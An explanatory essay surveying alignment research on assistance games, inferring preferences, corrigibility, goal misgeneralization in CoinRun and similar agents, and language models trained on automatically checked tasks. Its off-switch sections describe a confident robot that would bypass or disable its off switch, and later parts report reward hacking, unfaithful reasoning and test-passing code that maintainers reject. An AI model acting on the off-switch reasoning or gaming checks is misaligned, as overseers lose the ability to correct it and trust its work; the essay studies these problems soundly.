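When DeepMind announced XLand in 2021, one reader worried that its agents used their instructions only as information about how to earn reward, which would not make them willing to accept correction. The reader suggested adding one or more assistants to the games. An ordinary XLand agent would still see its own goal and receive its reward, while the assistants would see a description of that goal, watch the agent play, and infer its actual goal. Training across XLand's huge range of games might then produce an assistant that could follow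 instructions and refine its understanding by watching.

No published work seems to have tried this in XLand itself. The agents in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* still received their own goals. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses XLand-MiniGrid, a simplified grid version of XLand built by other researchers. The agent isn't given the goal or the rules and has to work them out from the objects it sees, the effects of its actions, and a reward at the end. This is still a different problem, because there is no other player whose wishes the agent could infer.

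In the XLand that Stooke and colleagues built, the description of a goal is the complete formula for the reward. An assistant that received this description would have nothing left to infer, so the designers would have to hide or blur part of it before anyone could run the proposal.

AssistanceZero is structured much like the proposal, with one player who knows the goal and a helper who doesn't. Its results also suggest a weakness in the XLand version, where the player being helped would be another reinforcement-learning agent. In Minecraft, such agents were poor stand-ins for people. An assistant might become very good at inferring the goals of XLand agents, which throw objects around until something works, but misread a person who throws objects around out of boredom.

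### Asking in words

The Minecraft assistant couldn't ask whether the player wanted a chimney. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending their method to chatbots by having one language model play a user with a hidden task while another tries to help. A third model, which can see the task, would judge whether the help succeeded. Asking good questions would then help the assistant score higher. However, a model would be judging the results, as in SIMA 2's practice loop, so the scores could contain the same kinds of error.

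*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without further training. In its method, REVOIR, a model lists several things the user might mean and estimates how well each fits the conversation. The model then generates possible answers to a question it could ask and estimates how much those answers would improve its action. It asks the question only if this improvement outweighs the burden on the user, as in the example of the hut and the tower.

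In one test, the assistant planned household tasks, such as making an omelette, for a simulated user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked, so the choice of questions evidently matters as well as the number.

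REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because acting first and hearing a complaint was often just as informative. This makes sense for a question about history, but less sense for a courier about to drive across a lawn, because complaining afterwards wouldn't repair the damage.

By contrast, raising the reasoning effort of ordinary reasoning models above a low setting led them to ask very few questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models used the extra effort to improve their answer instead of considering whether they had understood the request. Better reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model better at noticing that it should ask.

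REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and its users in these experiments were language models. Real people give vague answers, lose patience, and sometimes discover what they want only while answering.

### Preferences and mistakes can look the same

All these assistants need some assumption about how a person's wishes lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this assumption can't be inferred from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

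The player who lays blocks in a row could want a hut and be good at building one, want anything except a hut and be consistently terrible at getting what they want, or want nothing and just lay rows. All three explanations predict exactly the same actions. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching longer can't show which one is right.

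Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. "This person wants nothing and does the following" needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account is usually longer because it has to describe both the person's wishes and their forgetfulness, impatience and other biases. Reversing the wishes and the planner together adds almost nothing to the length. The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic account is short.

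They conclude that we have to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. People evidently have such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

The theorem shows that inferring what people want from their behaviour requires assumptions, but these can be ordinary. Laidlaw and colleagues told their five recorded players what to build, so they knew both the goal and the behaviour. They could then learn how people build and assume that new players would build similarly. Answers to questions are also behaviour, so interpreting them requires an assumption too, but few people would dispute that someone who asks for a hut usually wants one.

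This works less well when nobody can assign the goal beforehand. If someone plans to exercise every evening and watches television instead, an assistant has to decide whether they prefer television or lack willpower. Recordings of other people won't answer this question, because those people's goals are just as uncertain.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games that doesn't require the human to be rational. This lets researchers use better models of people, though they still have to choose which model to use.

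### A user with no way to correct the robot

A poor model of the user can do harm even when the user behaves sensibly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. To make an L, one of the remaining blocks goes on top and the other at the side, in either order. To make the other possible shape, which I'll call wide, both go at the side. The person places one block, then the robot places the last.

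Suppose the robot initially considers the wide shape 20% likely, and the person wants that shape. They place a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape always does this, and someone who wants an L does it half the time, so the robot calculates

P(wide | side) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still assigns the L a higher probability and puts its block on top. If the person had placed their block on top instead, the robot's probability for the L would have risen to 1. No move gets the person the shape they want, and this is true whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that its user can't correct it, at least in the short term.

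The paper addresses this by having the robot assume that the user knows how it draws conclusions. A user who wants an L could remove all doubt by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. The paper proves that a single round of this reasoning produces the best possible teamwork if each goal has moves unique to it and sending the signal has no downside for the user.

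The remedy depends on users who actually send signals. Suppose one user in five wants the wide shape, and each correct block earns +1 and each wrong one −1. The average reward for the last two blocks can then be worked out for each combination:

| Robot | Users who just build | Users who signal |
|---|---|---|
| Takes moves at face value | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Treats moves as signals | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The second robot makes no mistakes with users who know the convention, but it places a wrong block for a user who wants an L and happens to start at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this kind of worry by saying that their robot gives people more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. That is true of people who have learned to use it. The paper reports calculations for this two-shape example, not a test with human participants.

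The method also can't identify the user's goal in one step when there are many possible goals, because each goal would need a move that no other goal shares. The Minecraft game has over 20,000 possible actions, far fewer than its 10^400 possible goals, so its assistant has to learn the goal gradually.

### Deference that fades with confidence

People hope an assistant that is unsure of its goal will also let them switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to stop it.

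Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person if it suits them and −10 if it doesn't, and the person judges correctly 95% of the time. A robot that considers the plan 60% likely to be good expects 2 from going ahead and 5.5 from waiting, so it waits. At 99%, it expects 9.8 from going ahead and only 9.4 from waiting, because the person is more likely to stop a good plan by mistake than to prevent a bad one. A robot that maximizes the expected reward would then bypass the off switch.

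Arbital, a website that explained AI safety ideas, named this the problem of fully updated deference, and later work such as *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites it under that name. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a point that the creators of the off-switch game had also raised. If the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide.

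A defender can answer that the person loses little if the robot's confidence is justified. When a plan really has a 99% chance of being good, overruling a fallible person produces better results on average. But if the robot is 99% confident in a plan that has only a 60% chance of being good, it goes ahead, which is worth 2 on average, although waiting would have been worth 5.5. So the objection is strongest where the robot's model of the person is wrong, as with the player who lays rows out of habit.

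Carey examines such cases in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). For instance, if a programming error reverses the sign of the reward in the robot's model, the robot may ignore an instruction to shut down. One safeguard makes the robot defer if it has predicted the person's actions poorly so far. Carey accepts that this would stop some bad plans but argues that it can fail if other parts of the robot's model are also wrong. It might also miss the habit, because an assistant convinced that the player wants a hut expects rows, and its predictions are correct as long as the player keeps laying them.

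Designers could instead reward deference directly, so that it doesn't depend on the robot's uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* attributes to Christiano the idea that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance during training could make deference stable. But an agent trained this way might learn to defer only in situations that resemble its training.

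## CoinRun: the skill carries over and the goal does not

Like the courier that left its parcels at red doors, an agent can learn a goal its trainers never intended even when the reward is exactly right. The best-known real case comes from CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

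### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels. In the main version of the experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and in some other versions it was nearly always there. They then tested the agent from the main version on levels where the coin was at a random spot within reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In DeepMind's *coinrun videos*, which show a replication, the agent keeps going until time runs out and earns no reward.

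An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 new levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random, with no input from the screen, got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

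In DeepMind's replication, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization*, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward. The coin may have had some influence in the original experiment, though, because Langosco and colleagues' agent missed it less often than they calculated a policy that completely ignored it would.

The same thing happened in their other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

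### Two goals with the same score

On every training level with the coin at the end, getting the coin and running to the right-hand end earn the same 10 points. Reinforcement learning changes the policy only through differences in reward, so it cannot distinguish the two goals. Which one the agent learns depends on what its network picks up more easily. Running right works on every level, while finding the coin requires recognizing a few pixels.

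Now suppose the coin lies elsewhere in 2% of the training levels, and an agent that just runs right misses it in half of those. If neither agent ever dies, the one that looks for the coin averages 10 points. The one that runs right averages

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9,

so the wrong goal costs it only 1% of its reward. It would be easy to conclude that training won't notice.

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. One reason may be that the agent gets so much practice. A level lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 200 million training steps contain at least 200,000 attempts, about 4,000 of them with a moved coin. The agent also loses the full 10 points each time it misses the coin, even though the average loss across all levels is tiny.

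Some other games need more such levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the right goal and the wrong one require different behavior. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until this share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

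They also prove that training can settle on the wrong goal when the share of separating levels is too small. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops at a policy whose average score is within ε (epsilon) of the best possible. If the share of separating levels is no larger than ε, that policy may follow the wrong goal everywhere, because failing all of those levels would lower its average score by at most ε. The theorem doesn't show that training will settle on such a policy.

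An agent that learns from people's choices faces the same ambiguity. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an assistant learns to book flights by watching which ones Alice picks. She strongly dislikes stopovers and also prefers cheaper, daytime flights. In both choices the assistant sees, the only nonstop flight is a night flight, and she takes it. Her choices fit her real preferences, but they equally fit those of a traveller who hates stopovers and loves expensive night flights. If the assistant infers the second set of preferences, it may later book the flight she would like least.

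### Following the wrong partner

Langosco and colleagues set up CoinRun to produce the failure. DeepMind's researchers found it elsewhere, in an agent that a different team had built for another purpose.

This agent has to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world. The right order changes between attempts, and nobody tells the agent what it is. It gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. In training, a partner that visited the spheres in the right order was sometimes present, so the agent learned to follow it and to remember the route after it disappeared.

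For the test, the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it closely and kept losing reward. It did far worse than a random policy, which would usually score 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill and did less damage.

Unlike the CoinRun agent, this agent saw its reward, so it had the information it needed to notice that it was going wrong. But its partners in training had always known the right order, so it had probably never had to treat a negative reward as a reason to stop following a partner.

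*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, had already reported similar behaviour. When the partner led correctly for 900 steps and then began making mistakes, the agent kept following. If the partner left, the agent kept repeating the route it had seen, whether or not it was correct.

### When the reward comes late

Nothing was wrong with either agent's reward, so rewriting it wouldn't help. OpenAI's boat, by contrast, had a badly chosen reward, and it scored higher than human players while going round in circles. The CoinRun agent scores poorly on the reward it trained on, so anyone who keeps measuring that reward can see that something has gone wrong.

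But somebody has to keep measuring it. In a game, a program does this at every step. The red-door courier would look like a good one until customers complained, because it drives well and comes back with an empty van.

An agent that keeps learning during use could eventually correct itself, as Silver and Sutton hope, but another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows that it can do damage first. An agent earns 1 point for each tree it cuts down, and new trees appear faster when more are standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at cutting always increased its reward. Once it had become skilled, it usually cut down all the trees and spent a long time earning almost nothing before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, it never recovered. The reward was right throughout, since careful cutting earns more in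 the long run, but the agent got evidence of this only after it had cut down too many trees.

When people set the reward, it can also be hard to tell which kind of failure occurred. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few such questions, so "always give an informative answer" fitted the ratings as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, and they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward itself was wrong. The DeepMind researchers asked one of InstructGPT's creators, who guessed that the ratings on such questions had been inconsistent, but they did not determine which explanation was correct.

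### Varying what training keeps fixed

The obvious remedy is more varied training. In DeepMind's replication, placing the coin at random within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. Training with a wider range of partners was suggested as a similar fix for the partner-following agent.

A little variety in training doesn't always help as much. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region near the corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

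The harder problem is knowing what to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings the way she prefers. Its trainers could have varied the restaurant, the time and the guests without separating these two goals. Randomized simulators have the same limit. The walking robot in the earlier example fell on ice because its practice floors did not include ice.

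### Asking a person

If trainers can't foresee every difference, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The agent asked for help whenever it was unusually unsure which action to take, and a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, then chose the action.

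Asking for help improved results, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, which was the only change. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because help then often came early enough. A second method, which looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal state, did about as well as random asking.

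Armstrong and colleagues had a person choose between goals instead of actions. Their algorithm processed pictures from 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and produced two candidate rewards that both fitted the training levels. A person then compared two pictures, one for each candidate, and picked the one that showed success. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. An agent that pursued the average of both rewards, without the person's choice, got it in 65.4%.

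This improvement required only a single human choice. But the method needed pictures of the changed levels in advance, and it helps only if the intended goal is among the candidates. It also belongs to a company where some of the researchers work, and they haven't published the algorithm, so others can't easily check it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* discusses a more general version, in which the agent keeps every goal that fits its training and defers to people when those goals conflict. If it acts only when the same action fits all of them, it may ask people constantly. If it averages over the goals, the result depends on how likely it considered each one to begin with.

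A habit of asking questions can also carry over to problems where no question is needed. DeepMind's researchers gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown numbers. Each example included questions to the user about both values before the answer. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output the question "What's 6?"

### Looking for the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a program search for the levels that training would otherwise neglect. Their method relies on regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible result on a level:

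regret = best possible expected return − the agent's expected return.

Training then aims to minimize the policy's largest regret on any level, which is why the method is called minimax regret.

In the CoinRun example, an agent that runs to the right has no regret on levels with the coin at the end. On levels with a moved coin, it averages 5 points out of a possible 10, so its regret is 5. These levels make up only 2% of ordinary training, so its average regret there is 0.1. A program that picks the levels with the highest regret would choose only levels with a moved coin, which would raise the average regret 50-fold, to 5.

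The program looks for high regret rather than low scores because some levels are impossible. If walls surround the cheese, every mouse scores zero and none can learn anything. The regret is also zero, so the program ignores the level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for agents that can see the whole level, a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible score on any mix of the available levels. This holds however rare the separating levels were in the original mix. The proof assumes a program that always finds the worst levels, but real programs sometimes miss them.

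In practice, the program keeps a store of levels on which the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced version also makes small random changes to these levels. In the game with cheese in a corner, both versions worked when 1% of the original levels separated the goals, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. When the advanced version could calculate regret exactly, it worked in all three games even if only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

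The best possible score on a level can be calculated exactly in a small maze but seldom elsewhere. The realistic alternative is to use the agent's highest score so far on that level. In the game with keys and chests, this made the advanced version do worse than ordinary training. Chests were scarce in the separating levels, so the agent rarely did well there by chance, and the program underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best possible score.

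For human-set goals, the most serious limit is that the reward must be right on the unusual levels the search finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in exactly such cases. If the search found a town where customers' doors come in all colours, the written reward would still be right, because it counts correct addresses. But if it found a street where residents disagree about parcels left with neighbours, somebody would have to ask the residents, though the search might at least show which questions to ask.

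### A goal or a habit

The CoinRun agent may not have a goal at all. A sceptic could say that it has learned to press "right" and avoid whatever kills it, and that calling this a "goal" overstates it. Armstrong and colleagues describe their standard agent as too afraid to approach some monsters, but apologize in a footnote for the anthropomorphism.

The sceptic has some good evidence. In a post about an early version of the experiment, Koch, Langosco and colleagues call what the agent learned an "action space proxy", a rule about which way to move rather than an object to reach. The agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But if the agent's goal was to reach the wall, it should have stopped there, and when the researchers let the character pass through the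 wall, the character kept running in all 114 cases.

The agent's network may not even detect the coin. Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to trigger help for the agent. The controller given the raw image triggered help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal features triggered help less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It did so mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

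Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how well two explanations predict the agent's path, one that the agent is pursuing some reward and the other that it is reacting in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. The test worked on example paths that they constructed in a small grid, but it quickly needs too much computation in larger games, so it doesn't settle whether the CoinRun agent's behaviour is goal-directed.

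Newer evidence gives some support to describing agents as having goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Some trained on one object, and others on two in succession. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, including shapes and a colour that no agent had trained on, and recorded which object it reached first.

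The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even for features that the second object didn't have. Retraining an agent on the right goal may therefore leave part of the old goal in place.

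Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Trainers evidently can't rely on a simple rule to predict which feature an agent will learn to follow.

Consistent choices don't prove that an agent represents a goal, because a network that merely steers towards crosses would be consistent too. Blocking the usual route would show the difference, since only an agent that plans towards a goal would find a detour. Such an agent is more capable and, if its goal is wrong, harder to stop. None of the CoinRun results show this kind of planning.

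### The same failure in language models

Language models can learn a shortcut much like "run to the right". *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was right for every question, but the models learned to favour that position, even on kinds of questions absent from the training.

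A person who reads a model's explanation may not notice what influenced its answer. The paper cites a 2023 experiment in which the examples in a prompt always had A as the answer. The models then wrote arguments for A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Young of models that reason before they answer. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a misleading hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint but its final answer did not. Reading the reasoning would therefore reveal many cases that the final answers don't, though not all.

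A related effect, emergent misalignment, has attracted more attention. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that models trained to behave badly on one narrow task may also behave badly on unrelated ones, for example by giving malicious advice. This differs from CoinRun because the training itself rewarded bad behaviour. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats both as cases of unintended generalization and cites work in which further training on harmless data made a model less safe.

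Developers can supervise a model more closely by scoring each step of its reasoning instead of just the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step separately. That evidence does not show that step scoring would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. Each turn the red-door courier makes may be a good way to reach the door it is heading to, even if it is the wrong door.

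## Language models trained on tasks with automatic checkers

Today's language models learn some of their skills from tasks that a program can check. The checker runs tests on code, or compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and returns a reward. People then use the same models for work that humans judge, such as maintaining software or answering research questions. This is the closest case so far to what the commenter had in mind, because the models go from programmed rewards to real jobs.

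### A coding task as a game

*Research Update* (2025) from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, describes a typical coding task. The agent must write a function that extracts part of a text and counts each emoji as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. The programmer who originally wrote the function also wrote 26 tests for it. One test runs the function on a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, and checks that it returns the pizza as the second character.

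As a training exercise, this would work like a level in a game. The reward could be 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The program can restore the files after every attempt, so the model can try again thousands of times without human supervision. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares the reward for each attempt at a task with the average over several attempts at the same task, as the WITNESS training did. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each pass then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, and training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the two passing attempts. If all eight fail, each counts as 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

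The need for a checker limits which tasks a developer can use. METR, for example, cites documentation quality as something tests can't easily measure. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains one model on 100 hard maths problems with numerical answers and leaves out proofs, ambiguous questions and questions with several parts. A model trained this way therefore gets little practice with ambiguous requests, although its users will often make them.

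### Tic-tac-toe, poker and mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such skill carries over to other problems. It trained language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and three-card Kuhn poker. The model played both sides and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It saw no maths problems during training.

One side of a game is often easier to play than the other, so the researchers subtracted each side's average score from its results. If the starting player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the starter and 1.4 for the opponent. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning. Their responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

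The table shows average scores on eight tests, mostly in mathematics, before and after training. As a control, Liu and colleagues trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
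| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play helped every model and, on average, beat imitation for each one. But the last two models, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points, while the others gained between 8 and 10.5. Part of the benefit may therefore be that a model without such training learns to work through a problem before answering, which the last two could already do. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games. Kuhn poker is a three-card game that doesn't teach subjects like geometry, so the knowledge needed for the tests presumably came from the model's earlier training text.

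Liu and colleagues think the games taught general habits. They had GPT-4.1 look for these habits in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which makes sense because fewer maths problems call for them. These counts fit the explanation, but they can't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

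Comparing opponents gives better evidence that the content of the games mattered. When the model played against random moves, training collapsed. When it played against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses.

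In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that also processes images, on visual games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 by 10 board, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to tell whether the object had turned 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting earned 0.1.

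After training on both games, the model's average on three visual maths tests rose from 47.7 to 50.6, and on two geometry tests from 44.8 to 57.1. Its score on college-level questions from several subjects rose by 2 points, and its general visual ability hardly changed. Two controls used only Snake. In the first, random labels for the best and worst moves produced almost no gain, so the reward had to be correct. The second showed that the method mattered as well as the data, because training the model to copy correct answers from the same data made it worse at maths and geometry.

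However, the prompts for Snake contained reasoning advice written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by counting steps along the grid. Training on Snake raised the maths average from 47.7 to 49.4 with this advice, but only to 48.0 without it. About 70% of the total gain from Snake came from a different set of questions, on arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks.

Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat one trained specifically on mathematics. It led by half a point on the maths tests and by 28.7 points on geometry. The geometry lead arose mainly because the maths-trained model scored 3.8 on a test where the untrained model had scored 45.6. A drop that large looks more like the result of wrongly formatted answers than of lost geometry knowledge.

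Work from 2026 supports some transfer, but only under certain conditions. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding wins doesn't distinguish reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that work in one game. Its method gives extra weight to games in which the model reasoned abstractly, with substantial reported gains in mathematics and coding. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a model using the moves that a search program ranks highest. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 24.1 to 36.6 on six maths tests and tripled its win rate in unfamiliar games to 45%. But the gains depended on whether the model could turn the rankings into decisions, and neither making legal moves nor reasoning for longer was enough.

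These projects change the method instead of repeating the 2025 experiments, so they don't confirm the earlier numbers. In October, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) still said it was "actively debated" how far reinforcement learning transfers beyond its training domain, but argued that the conflicting findings can be reconciled.

The gains are generally larger than the few points that WITNESS's training added on outside tests. But nearly all of these tests have an answer key, so the gains show that skill transfers from one written standard to another.

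### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can directly compare an automatic checker with a human reviewer by giving both the same code. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model from Anthropic, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions and found that none was ready to use.

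Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to finish one of them. The original programmers took 1.3 hours on an average task, so the agent still saved time, but code that passed the tests still needed work before a project could accept it.

METR did this review itself, on very few solutions. In a larger follow-up in March, METR (2026) asked four people who maintain such projects to judge 296 changes written by five models, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these had bad style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

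The maintainers' judgments also varied somewhat. METR slipped in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

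The models may still have been capable of satisfying a maintainer. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now about a year old. But the tests evidently didn't cover much of what a maintainer wants, and training only on the tests would not have rewarded a model for learning it.

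A language model could pass every automatic check and still fail to do what people wanted, because the checker may test only part of the task. Similarly, a delivery firm's computer can confirm that every parcel reached its address, but a resident has to report that one was left in a pond.

### Two papers and their original authors

Research is harder to grade because part of the work is deciding what counts as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tabular data. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings.

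Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, although the researchers had to fix a bug in the surrounding software. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

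The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own early approaches. But the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments and wrote up negative results instead. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting distribution shift, all of which failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

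The agents could have known that something was wrong. They regularly sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never started again with a better approach, even though both had spent less than half of their model budget.

A second test on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures. Two research questions are still a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. I don't think these doubts change the verdict on the papers, which did not even meet the page limit, but they may affect how the researchers explain the failures. The researchers blame poor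 judgement and a lack of creativity, while some of their co-authors see mistakes in reasoning.

The experiment also doesn't show whether training with automatic checkers caused the weakness, because it didn't compare models trained in different ways. A research project differs from a coding exercise in length as well as in who judges it. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since a similar agent had previously built and released a phone app on its own, but an app is also much easier to test than a research project.

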